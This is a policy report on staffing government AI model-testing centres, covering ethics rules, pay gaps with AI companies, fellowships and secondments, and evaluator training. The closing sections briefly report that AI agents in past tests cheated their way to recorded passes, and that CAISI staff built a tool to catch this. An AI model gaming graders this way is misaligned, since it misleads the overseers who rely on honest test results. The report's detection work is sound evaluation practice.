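Some conflict-of-interest rules are looser for part-time experts hired as "special government employees", a status for people whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Section 209 bars ordinary employees from accepting outside pay for their government work, but it doesn't apply to special government employees. A company could therefore keep paying a researcher who spends a few months advising an agency. Special government employees also have more freedom to represent other clients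 before the government.

Section 208 still applies to them, though agencies can waive it for advisory committee members when the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. The status solves the problem of pay but leaves in place most of the limits on what the person may work on. A researcher on an AI company's payroll could perhaps help an agency with its testing software, but could not evaluate that company's models.

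### The ruling on unvested stock

Employees can't sell shares they have been promised but don't yet own. Technology companies commonly grant restricted stock units, which turn into shares, or "vest", in installments while the person remains employed. People who leave usually lose whatever hasn't vested. Tech Force wanted to borrow managers from companies without making the managers give up their unvested stock.

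The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved the plan in March 2026, in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). The managers take one or two years of unpaid leave but formally remain company employees, so their stock continues to vest. The office had to decide whether this vesting amounts to outside pay for government work. It considered a typical case in which a large public company granted an employee stock in December 2024, vesting quarterly over three years, and the employee spent 2026 in government. A third of the grant would vest during that year.

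The office concluded that this arrangement does not on its face break section 209, because the stock rewards earlier work for the company and has no "intentional, direct link" to the government job. This was partly because the company had set the terms before anyone discussed government service and would let the stock vest during other kinds of leave too. The company could break the law if it made new grants during the government job, or if it gave employees who take leave to join the government better benefits than those who take comparable leave for other work.

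The ruling has limits that matter for AI evaluators. OPM had asked the lawyers to assume that recruits would be recused from any matter affecting their company, so the opinion does not settle the conflict under section 208. It also does not cover start-up stock or top executives' pay packages. The hypothetical company in the opinion was publicly traded and had many kinds of customers, whereas OpenAI, one of the program's partners, was privately held at the time.

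The arrangement has so far affected few people. OPM planned to recruit more than 100 managers from over 20 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Palantir, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). In late May, FedScoop reported that about 15 were in the hiring process and that the first was to start at OPM the following week.

### Strict rules or looser ones

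Critics of the ruling worry most about section 208. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" there. He doubts recusal will be easy, because nobody can say how often it will be necessary until the jobs are defined. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington objects to the leave itself. She argues that if outsiders are better suited to the work, they should quit their companies and join the government. Her group also asks why the government needs to borrow technologists after pushing out thousands of its own.

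OPM argues that the old reading of the law kept good people away for no useful purpose. A manager who joined for a year would take a pay cut and lose stock already promised for past work. The Office of Legal Counsel cites President Kennedy, who warned in 1961 that ethics rules could create needless obstacles to recruiting experts. The argument has some merit, because someone who modernizes a housing department's software has few chances to help a chip company, and making them forfeit its stock protects the public very little.

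The argument is much weaker for evaluators. Their findings can directly affect the value of the few companies most likely to have employed them, and a borrowed manager will probably return to one of those companies within two years. Even an honest finding against a competitor would look suspect. A testing team could still borrow such people to build tools or teach methods, but judgments about particular models should be left to people who have sold their shares and left their companies, or who never worked for one.

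## The pay gap with AI companies

A researcher who leaves an AI company to test models for a government will probably take a large pay cut, on top of any loss from selling shares. In 2026, technical jobs at the American testing center pay at most $197,200 a year. The closest equivalent at OpenAI pays a salary of at least $310,000, plus shares.

### American grades and their ceiling

The US government pays most of its civilian office staff on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. Staff in expensive areas also get a locality supplement, which is 33.94 percent in Washington. By law the total can't exceed $197,200 (Kupor, *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, 2025).

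Experienced staff reach that ceiling well before the top of the scale. In Washington, grade 15 employees reach it at step 6, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, so the last four steps bring no raise. FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* lists a supplement of 46.34 percent for San Francisco, where the center has its other office. With that supplement, a grade 15 employee would reach the ceiling at step 3. The government therefore has the least room to raise salaries in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic hire.

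NIST, the center's parent agency, groups the 15 grades into five broad pay bands and ties pay to performance. The center advertises evaluator jobs in the top two bands. On NIST's 2026 chart for Washington, scientists and engineers earn $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV (grades 13 and 14) and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V (grade 15). The bands give managers more freedom to set pay than fixed steps do, but the maximum is the same, even for the head of a division.

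The pay ceiling rises slowly. In December 2025 the center offered a research scientist up to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. After the 1 percent federal raise in January, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a maximum of $197,200. Keller's *OPM plans a 3.8% January 2027 raise for federal law enforcement staff* (2026) reports that President Trump's plan for 2027 would freeze pay for most civilian staff. The freeze becomes final only when Trump signs an order, and Congress could still overrule it.

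People often accept lower pay in government in return for job security, but CAISI offers less security than they might expect. In July 2026 it advertised an appointment that managers could extend for up to four years. It also warned applicants that they might have to serve a one-year trial and would then lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest.

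### Exceptions to the ceiling

Senior scientific posts outside the General Schedule pay up to $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system and $209,600 elsewhere. Agencies can also get "special rates" for occupations they struggle to fill. In January 2026 the government used these to give some law enforcement staff a raise of 3.8 percent instead of 1 percent. A 3.8 percent raise would give an evaluator earning $160,000 about $6,000 more a year.

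The most generous exception is critical position pay, which lets an agency set a higher salary for a particular post. The post must require an extremely high level of expertise and be critical to an important mission, and the agency must show that it needs the extra pay to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, says agencies have used the authority "sparingly" and attributes this to unnecessary rules. Since August 26, 2026, agencies have been able to request up to $253,100 without proving "exceptional circumstances". OPM's director can now approve salaries above that amount, which previously needed the president's written approval.

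At most 800 posts across the government can have critical position pay at once. Employees who receive it get no locality supplement, and they cannot appeal a later salary cut if the agency warned them in advance. A researcher who gives up unvested shares to take such a post therefore accepts some risk.

In May 2026 Trump approved salaries of up to $400,000 under this authority. Northey (2026), in *Trump ups ante for recruiting feds who can secure critical minerals*, described the move as an effort to recruit people who could negotiate minerals deals, and doubted that it would be easy to draw them from Wall Street. The White House memo, *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, is somewhat broader. It allows up to 400 posts for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals, and its aims include the supply of advanced materials as well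 as minerals. But all the posts must support "investment programs related to national security", so the approval does not cover people who test AI models.

OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) lists the Commerce Department among the agencies expected to use the $400,000 limit. The department could therefore pay someone who finances a mine about twice as much as it can pay the most senior evaluator in NIST's pay bands.

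The center could close that difference without a second presidential memo by asking OPM, under the August rules, to approve $400,000 for an evaluator. It could use the companies' job advertisements as the evidence of market pay that OPM requires. Kupor lists "advanced research leaders" among the suitable candidates. Places could become scarce, though, because the 400 investment posts count toward the limit of 800.

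### The British allowance

UK AISI pays a civil service salary plus a "technical allowance". According to AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 advertisement for people to attack models' safeguards, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 including the allowance. A mid-level recruit at level 5 gets a base salary of £61,620 and an allowance of £43,380 to £53,380. At level 7, the highest, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605.

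AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* tells applicants that the allowance is ordinary pay, which staff can spend as they like. But it doesn't count toward their pension, to which the institute contributes 28.97 percent of base salary only. For someone whose full pay is £145,000, the contribution is about £21,600, or 15 percent of the total.

Britain has made its pay exception routine. The institute publishes the allowance for each level, so candidates can see it before applying, whereas an American manager has to make a case to OPM for each post. Top pay is still similar, since £145,000 is about $193,000, slightly less than the American ceiling. This and all the conversions below assume an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

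This section leaves out the EU AI Office, which hires specialists on the EU's contract grades, because current salary figures for its technical posts are not available.

### What the companies offer

OpenAI's Preparedness team tracks whether the company's models could cause severe harm, which makes it a close match for a government testing team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) offered a base salary of $310,000 to $460,000. Salaries for the company's other safety research posts range from $250,000 at the low end for alignment researchers to $500,000 at the high end for those who study frontier cybersecurity risks.

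Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what advanced models can do and builds defenses against them. Two of its job listings, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* and *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, gave a salary range of $320,000 to $850,000 in spring 2026. The top of that range is a poor guide to a typical offer, because the cyber post was open to senior candidates who would set the research strategy. It may also be out of date, since a job aggregator's June listing for the cyber post gives a maximum of $485,000.

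| Post | Annual salary | Additional pay |
|---|---|---|
| American center, technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | Federal benefits |
| UK AISI, most technical offers | £65,000–£145,000 (about $86,000–$193,000) | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base |
| OpenAI, Preparedness researcher | $310,000–$460,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
| OpenAI, frontier cybersecurity risks | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
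| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | $320,000–$850,000 (spring 2026) | Benefits |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | $555,000 | Shares |

The last figure comes from Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity*. The company jobs in the table are in San Francisco, where the cost of living is high. Many British candidates will instead compare UK AISI's offer with jobs in London, where the pay gap may be smaller.

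An employee's shares can be worth more than their salary. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A few very large grants can pull this average far above what most employees get, so it is not a reliable guide to a normal offer. OpenAI also gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech.

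The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that this average is about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public. Stock compensation equaled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of around 6 percent at 18 technology companies. Spending on that scale may not last, so governments should be careful about designing a permanent pay system around it.

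### Two years in government or at a company

A research engineer with several years of experience might be choosing between a job at a company and a two-year Tech Force appointment in government. In WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026), Kupor says the program will help people return to the private sector afterward if they want to.

At the American center, a salary in the middle of band IV is about $154,000 a year, or $309,000 over two years. At UK AISI, the middle of level 5 is £110,000 a year, or $293,000 over two years. The employer's pension contribution of about £17,900 a year raises the two-year total to about £256,000, or $340,000.

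The midpoint of the salary range for OpenAI's Preparedness team is $385,000 a year, or $770,000 over two years. The value of the shares is a guess, because OpenAI's job advertisements don't list how many a new employee gets. The table uses an assumed grant that vests evenly and is worth $500,000 a year at the starting price, a third of the company's average. It leaves out tax, raises and bonuses, as well as benefits at OpenAI and the American center.

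| What happens to the shares | Two years at OpenAI | Compared with the American center | Compared with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They become worthless | $770,000 | 2.5 times | 2.3 times |
| They lose half their value | $1.27 million | 4.1 times | 3.7 times |
| They keep their value | $1.77 million | 5.7 times | 5.2 times |
| They double in value | $2.77 million | 9.0 times | 8.1 times |

If an engineer received a grant equal to OpenAI's $1.5 million average and the share price stayed constant, the two-year total would be $3.77 million, about 12 times the American salary. If the shares became worthless, the engineer would still earn $461,000 more at OpenAI than at the American center.

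An engineer who already works at a company loses much less if they can take unpaid leave while their existing shares continue to vest, as Tech Force allows for managers. They then lose only the difference in salary, about $461,000, plus any new shares they would have been granted. For someone with a large grant, this closes more of the pay gap than any federal raise could, though recusal would still limit which models they could test.

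### Does pay decide who comes?

Some people accept the pay cut. UK AISI tells applicants that its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it doesn't say how many, how senior they were or what they earned before. Neither institute appears to publish the share of candidates who reject its offers or their reasons, which would be the best evidence of how much the pay gap deters people.

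To compete with company pay, the British institute offers recruits access to several developers' models before release, the freedom to publish, and direct contact with the officials who make decisions. Company researchers can't normally study rivals' unreleased models, because developers have no reason to share them with competitors. AISI also promises talented recruits early responsibility for important problems. These attractions probably matter most to people who already worry about the risks of AI. A government can hire such people at well below market pay, but it is unclear whether there are enough of them.

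Senior recruits do not always stay. By November 2026, AISI listed Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Nothing on its careers page suggests that either left over money.

The lack of job openings suggests that low pay is not the main obstacle to hiring. On September 30, 2026, all six teams described in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* were "not hiring at this time", and UK AISI had no open technical roles in November. If pay were the main obstacle, these institutes would more likely have vacancies that stayed open for months. A shortage of money or approved posts is a better explanation, at least for the American center, and raising salaries wouldn't help while it has no vacancies. This evidence is weak, because a team can stop hiring for other reasons, such as a reorganization.

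The economists Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) tested the effect of government pay more directly in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, using a Mexican program that randomly chose whether to offer 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month for a job in each place. The higher salary attracted applicants of higher ability and made people more likely to accept the job. The economists found no sign that it attracted people with less interest in public service.

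The Mexican program recruited community development workers, and the higher salary was only a third more than the lower one, so the experiment can't show how an AI researcher would respond to a company that pays five times as much. It does weaken the argument that higher pay would fill a testing team with people who don't care about its purpose.

### How close to the market is close enough?

One view is that governments only need to come close to market pay. They can't match a company whose shares might double, but some researchers will accept less in exchange for access and influence, as long as they can afford to. Someone who would take half their current salary may still refuse a third of it, so on this view a moderate raise could bring in people who already want the job.

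Measured by salary alone, the gap grows with seniority in dollars, as critics of this view object, but in proportion it grows only at the most senior posts. The bottom of OpenAI's Preparedness range is about $188,000 above the bottom of the American center's range, or about 2.5 times as much. The top is about $263,000 above the top of the center's range, or about 2.3 times as much. The Head of Preparedness salary is 2.8 times the top of the center's range, and Anthropic's $850,000, if it still applies, is more than four times.

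The objection is stronger when it includes shares and future raises. The multimillion-dollar bonuses went to some research and engineering staff, who were probably the people OpenAI most feared losing. A junior evaluator on $121,785 can expect raises for years, but a senior one at the pay ceiling can expect only the government's annual adjustment. Senior evaluators decide what to test, judge whether the elicitation was good enough and teach everyone else, so a government could hire plenty of capable juniors at current pay and still lack people who can tell when their results are wrong.

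Paying a whole team near market rates would be expensive for a testing center, but the cost would be small relative to a national budget. The table starts from IFP's cost estimate and shows the annual cost of 100 evaluators if overheads stay at $155,000 per evaluator.

| Pay per evaluator | Annual cost of 100 evaluators |
|---|---|
| $195,000, IFP's estimate | $35 million |
| $253,100, the usual limit for critical position pay | $41 million |
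| $385,000, the middle of OpenAI's Preparedness salary range | $54 million |
| $885,000, the same salary plus cash in place of $500,000 in shares | $104 million |

Matching OpenAI's salaries but not its shares would therefore add $19 million a year, nearly as much as the entire $20 million that H.R. 9363 would authorize for the American center. If overheads rose in proportion to salaries, the total would be about $69 million instead of $54 million. In Britain, raising 100 evaluators from £110,000 to the same salary would cost about £18 million a year before pensions, or 27 percent of UK AISI's £66 million budget, though London would probably require less.

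A cheaper plan is to pay market salaries only to the people who lead the work. Raising ten evaluators from $195,000 to $400,000 would cost just over $2 million a year and use ten of the government's 800 places for critical position pay. The ten would also face the restrictions on senior officials' later jobs, which apply once basic pay reaches $197,220, and colleagues who do similar work for half as much could resent the difference. The raises would come out of the center's $10 million appropriation and cost as much as about six ordinary evaluators. They would be worth the money if the leading posts would otherwise stay empty, but not if the same people would have come for $195,000.

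## Fellowships, secondments and other borrowed staff

A government that can't match company salaries can sometimes borrow people whom someone else pays. In a secondment, an employee temporarily works for another organization and then returns. A fellowship is a fixed-term placement that a nonprofit or a government program arranges, often for people with no job to go back to. Both could help the American testing center, which seems to lack money more than applicants.

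### Loans from universities and nonprofits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets US agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run under long-term government sponsorship. It doesn't cover companies, so an agency can't use it to borrow a researcher from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI might qualify through its nonprofit arm, but LawAI considers this unclear. Independent researchers don't qualify, because they have no employer to lend them. Nonprofits that test what frontier models can do, such as METR, are probably eligible.

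To arrange an IPA loan, an agency first identifies a particular person, who must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. If the lender is new to the program, the agency must also certify that the lender is a nonprofit, which it can't do until it has someone to borrow. The certification is permanent, and other agencies may be able to rely on it. The agency and the lender then negotiate terms. LawAI thinks this could take only days in a crisis, or around two weeks or more if an agency's lawyers had to deal with many lenders at once. Much of the usual three to six months is therefore probably spent waiting for paperwork to be processed.

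The lender and the agency can split the cost however they like. If the lender kept paying the full salary, the testing center would pay only the overheads. At IFP's rates, ten borrowed evaluators would cost the center about $1.55 million a year instead of $3.5 million. A foundation can fund the lender, though it usually can't fund the agency directly.

Borrowing staff has not been cheap in practice. The National Science Foundation's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) cites a 2018 finding that staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act bring benefits but cost the government more than comparable federal employees. GAO reported that in fiscal 2017 the foundation began asking home institutions to contribute, but only 10 percent of new borrowed staff's salary and benefits.

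An IPA loan can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it once for up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must go back to the lender for at least 12 months. Borrowed staff can lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but they can't give federal employees their annual performance ratings. OPM's written guidance is less clear. It states that they "may exercise supervision over federal employees", and GAO found that this doesn't fully reflect the advice OPM gives agencies that ask, according to HSToday. On a testing team, a METR researcher could decide how to test a new model and who does which part, while a permanent manager handled the appraisals.

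The lender can also take the person back at any time, though OPM recommends 30 days' notice where possible. The loan ends automatically if the person stops working for the lender. One expert told LawAI that academics can struggle to get their universities to release them even in ordinary times and with plenty of warning.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits among the ways to work with the testing center. The center was looking for AI research engineers, cyber experts and structural biologists, among others, so these routes could bring in skilled evaluators. No count of its guests is available.

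The European Commission also borrows staff, known as seconded national experts, who stay on their home employers' payrolls. No count of borrowed staff is available for the EU AI Office or UK AISI, so it is unclear how much of either body's testing depends on borrowed staff.

### Fellowships paid for by nonprofits

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works. They then talk to possible hosts and, if both sides agree, work full-time at one of them for one or two years. The host directs the work and Horizon funds it. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). A more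 recent notice at Rutgers University gives a range of $78,000 to more than $190,000.

Horizon doesn't try to match company pay. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle that a very high salary would attract people who wouldn't later accept government pay. Selection is slow. Applications for the 2027 fellowship closed on August 30, 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), so even someone who starts in January will have waited four months.

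In mid-2026 Horizon added a faster program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which it announced in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The program places experienced people in executive branch offices "as soon as possible". Fellows earn from $170,000 to more than $200,000, and senior fellows start at $250,000 (Ogar 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). A senior fellow earns at least $52,800 more than the most the testing center can normally pay its own technical staff. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers people who hold or have held a clearance because they can start sooner.

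TechCongress, another nonprofit, sends technologists to work for members and committees of Congress. Its 2026 fellows advise on subjects such as export controls, data privacy and energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. One is helping the House Appropriations Committee keep better track of its proceedings.

TechCongress came closer to supplying evaluators in 2024, when it recruited several technologists with at least seven years' experience to spend a year in federal agencies. The stipend was $190,000, according to WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship*. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* lists possible tasks including research on red-teaming and "informing the automated capability evaluations other AI/ML engineers are building". Even these fellows would mainly have advised the people who built the tests.

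### Fellowships the government runs, and managers from companies

The US Digital Corps recruits early-career technologists for two years. Three fellows who graduated in July 2026 redesigned the website where agencies look for approved cloud services, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Others built a public dashboard on organ transplants or modernized a medical research library. Some fellows worked in cybersecurity, which is closer to what a testing team needs. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which is smaller and began in 2012, brings in people from technology companies and startups for one year.

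Tech Force also borrows managers nominated by its partner companies. Nine more companies joined in June 2026, including the AI firm Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. This lets the government borrow staff from the companies that the IPA excludes, but they are managers rather than evaluators.

| Program | Latest group with a known size | Where they work | Main work |
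|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | 27 (2025) | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Policy |
| TechCongress | 15 (2026) | Congress | Policy |
| US Digital Corps | 71 graduates (2026) | Agencies | Software, data, cybersecurity |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 17 (2026) | 10 agencies | Technology projects |
| Tech Force managers | About 15 being hired (May 2026) | Agencies | Managing technology projects |

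Horizon's figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and the number of Presidential Innovation Fellows comes from FedScoop. The five groups total about 145 people, and none of the programs exists mainly to test models. A few fellows may still test them, since Horizon has placed people in the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center. Horizon's Rapid Response program also seeks people with AI evaluation skills, though it seeks policy specialists too.

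A government that wants evaluators will probably do better with IPA loans from organizations that already test models. But these loans are harder to scale up, because an organization such as METR loses an evaluator for each one it lends, and its own work is also useful to the government.

### How many fellows stay

Kuang (2026), who runs the Digital Corps, reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87 percent of the 71 fellows who graduated in 2026, or about 62, are continuing in full-time government jobs. GSA, the agency that houses the program, reported a "two-year retention rate" of 97 percent for the cohort that started in 2022. The difference probably doesn't mean that retention fell, because the earlier figure seems to count people who completed the two-year fellowship, while the later one counts people who stayed after it.

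The 87 percent figure is based on what graduates planned or had agreed to do as of the week they finished. It excludes anyone who quit before graduating and doesn't measure how many will still be in government a year later. Still, it is high for young software engineers with other options.

Evaluators would probably stay at a lower rate than other engineers, because AI companies offer them much higher pay than ordinary software companies offer other engineers, and because the testing center may have no vacancy for them. IPA staff are the least likely to stay, since they still have a job at the organization that lent them.

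Horizon aims to move its fellows into permanent public service. Many get full-time offers from their host offices or elsewhere in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner sees this as part of the problem, because it extends the influence of the fellowship's funders.

### Whose interests do borrowed staff serve?

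In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) recounted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators who led on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Critics argued that the fellows would turn Congress toward AI's long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

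Open Philanthropy, which had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, incubated Horizon's fellowship and gave it almost $3 million for its first class. Open Philanthropy's main backers, Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, have supported effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "a conflict of interest" for the AI industry to place staff where they might write the laws that govern it.

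Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and lets hosts and fellows decide what to work on. Its fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies. He said some fellows who came from AI companies are critical of those companies. By the Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

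These replies are a better answer to the charge that donors give orders than to the charge that they influence who works in government offices. A foundation that worries about long-term risks can change what an office discusses by paying for someone who knows the subject, even if nobody tells that person what to say. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their views, but it can't control who applies.

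There is little evidence that fellows have changed policy for a donor's benefit. The Examiner points to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for advanced chips. His office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many people who work on national security also want to keep such chips from China, so Banks could have written the same bill without a fellow.

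Zwetsloot's better argument is that a government without its own experts has to rely on companies. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, while Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The comparison is limited because lobbyists visit an office openly on behalf of clients, while fellows work inside it as staff. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs its own permanent experts.

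The risk is different for borrowed evaluators. Another team can repeat a test of a model and check the result, which isn't possible with an adviser's private conversation with a senator. A borrowed evaluator has more room to influence which dangers the team tests for and how hard it tries to draw out a model's abilities. Someone whose employer has spent years warning about one danger might look for it first, perhaps with good reason.

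Existing safeguards mostly concern the borrowed person's own interests. IPA staff generally follow federal conflict-of-interest rules, and after a loan ends they can't advise their lender in connection with their government work. TechCongress required its agency fellows to sign a no-conflict statement that also covered the financial interests of partners and dependents. These safeguards don't clearly cover a lender's donors. A fellow paid with Open Philanthropy's money could own no shares in OpenAI and still look like a poor choice to judge its models. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing who funds each borrowed evaluator and keeping evaluators off tests of any developer with close ties to their funder.

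### How much work fits into a term

Borrowed staff spend part of their term learning the job. If that takes six months, a one-year fellow does six months of independent work and a two-year fellow does eighteen. At TechCongress's stipend of $190,000 a year, each month of independent work costs about $31,700 with a one-year fellow and $21,100 with a two-year one.

The last column below shows how many posts an agency would need to keep filled to have an average of ten people past their ramp-up.

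| Length of stay | Example | Productive months | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Presidential Innovation Fellows | 6 | 20 |
| 24 months | Longest Horizon placement | 18 | 14 |
| 30 months | Typical Digital Corps stay, according to MeriTalk | 24 | 13 |
| 48 months | Longest continuous IPA loan | 42 | 12 |

Extending terms from one year to two saves six posts, while extending them from two years to four saves only two more.

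The table assumes that a successor arrives on the day each person leaves. If the agency starts looking for a replacement only then, and an IPA loan takes three to six months to arrange, a one-year post produces six months of useful work every fifteen to eighteen months. The end of a term can also be less productive than the middle. On a small testing team, a one-year fellow who is recused for two months while discussing a job with a developer could do four months of useful work instead of six.

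Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, the renamed White House technology unit, argues for an upper limit on time served. Her recruits serve two years and can usually renew for two more. After four years in government, "you're not really coming in with that private-sector perspective anymore", she said in Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*. Recent outside experience matters in AI testing because methods change with each generation of models. That is a reason to bring in new people regularly, but it doesn't justify a one-year term for someone who has to spend half of it learning.

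One-year terms make more sense for people who already test models elsewhere. If an evaluator from METR needed only three months to learn the agency's software and procedures, a one-year loan would give nine productive months, compared with six for the fellow who started from scratch.

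## How long it takes to train an evaluator

Neither UK AISI nor the American center appears to have published how long a new evaluator needs before working independently. Six months is a reasonable guess for a capable engineer who has never tested a frontier model. The time depends on what recruits already know and how much of the job they can learn by reading. Sociologists who studied physicists at work found that the physicists learned less from reading alone than one might expect.

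### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and contact with skilled people. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Journals carried articles about the laser, and several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. People who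 had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Scientists building a laser from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

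Even the experts didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found it impossible to machine. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and so did an American laboratory that used lengths of aluminum banister rail.

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain every failure, because some of the scientists deliberately kept details from competitors. Collins also thought this new, experimental field was probably unusually good for illustrating his argument.

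MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), and found a similar dependence on experience among bomb designers. One interviewee said that a newcomer with a background in relevant physics needs "five years to become useful" (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study). Full training might take ten. Designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still had to judge which parts of a simulation to trust. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't.

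MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. The Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay doesn't measure tacit knowledge alone. The designers' estimates also need some caution, because some of the laboratories' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and MacKenzie accepts that a cruder bomb would demand less judgment.

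These studies suggest that a government testing team needs some staff who have already run evaluations, and that newcomers need to work beside them, because published methods aren't enough even for clever people. The studies don't show how long this takes in AI, where the conditions for learning are better. Software can be copied exactly, so anyone who downloads UK AISI's Inspect gets the same program, with no equivalent of the overlong wire. Evaluators can also repeat a test many times and read a record of each step, while bomb designers had few tests and couldn't put instruments where they most wanted them.

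Evaluators have one disadvantage compared with the laser builders, who knew at once whether they had succeeded, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins later studied physicists searching for gravitational waves, who disagreed about whether a detector that found nothing was broken or working correctly. There is the same doubt about a low score on an AI test, since the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to detect it.

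### What evaluators have to learn

Evaluators can learn much of the programming and statistics they need through study. For example, a graduate in a quantitative subject may start the job knowing how to calculate the margin of error on a test score. If a model passes half of a 40-task test, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way, assuming the tasks are independent. With 498 tasks, it is about 4 points.

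Other skills come mainly from practice:

- Elicitation. Evaluators learn which failures are worth another attempt with a different prompt or tool. Advice written for one model may not suit the next.
- Reading transcripts. An agent's transcript contains its instructions, its commentary and reasoning, the tools it used and what those tools returned. Evaluators learn which parts of this long record to read closely.
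- Spotting broken tasks and cheating. A task may be impossible because of a mistake in its design, or so loosely scored that a model can pass without doing what the designer wanted.
- Judging low scores. Evaluators have to decide whether the model or the test was at fault, and usually nobody can tell them the right answer.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that studying what agents did, as well as whether they passed, helped the institute avoid mistaken claims about the agents' abilities.

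### Catching a false pass

In late 2025, CAISI searched the records of its past agent tests for cheating. Staff built an AI tool to flag suspicious transcripts, then checked every case of successful cheating they reported. These checks changed how the scores should be interpreted, because the grading software had recorded passes that didn't show the ability being tested.

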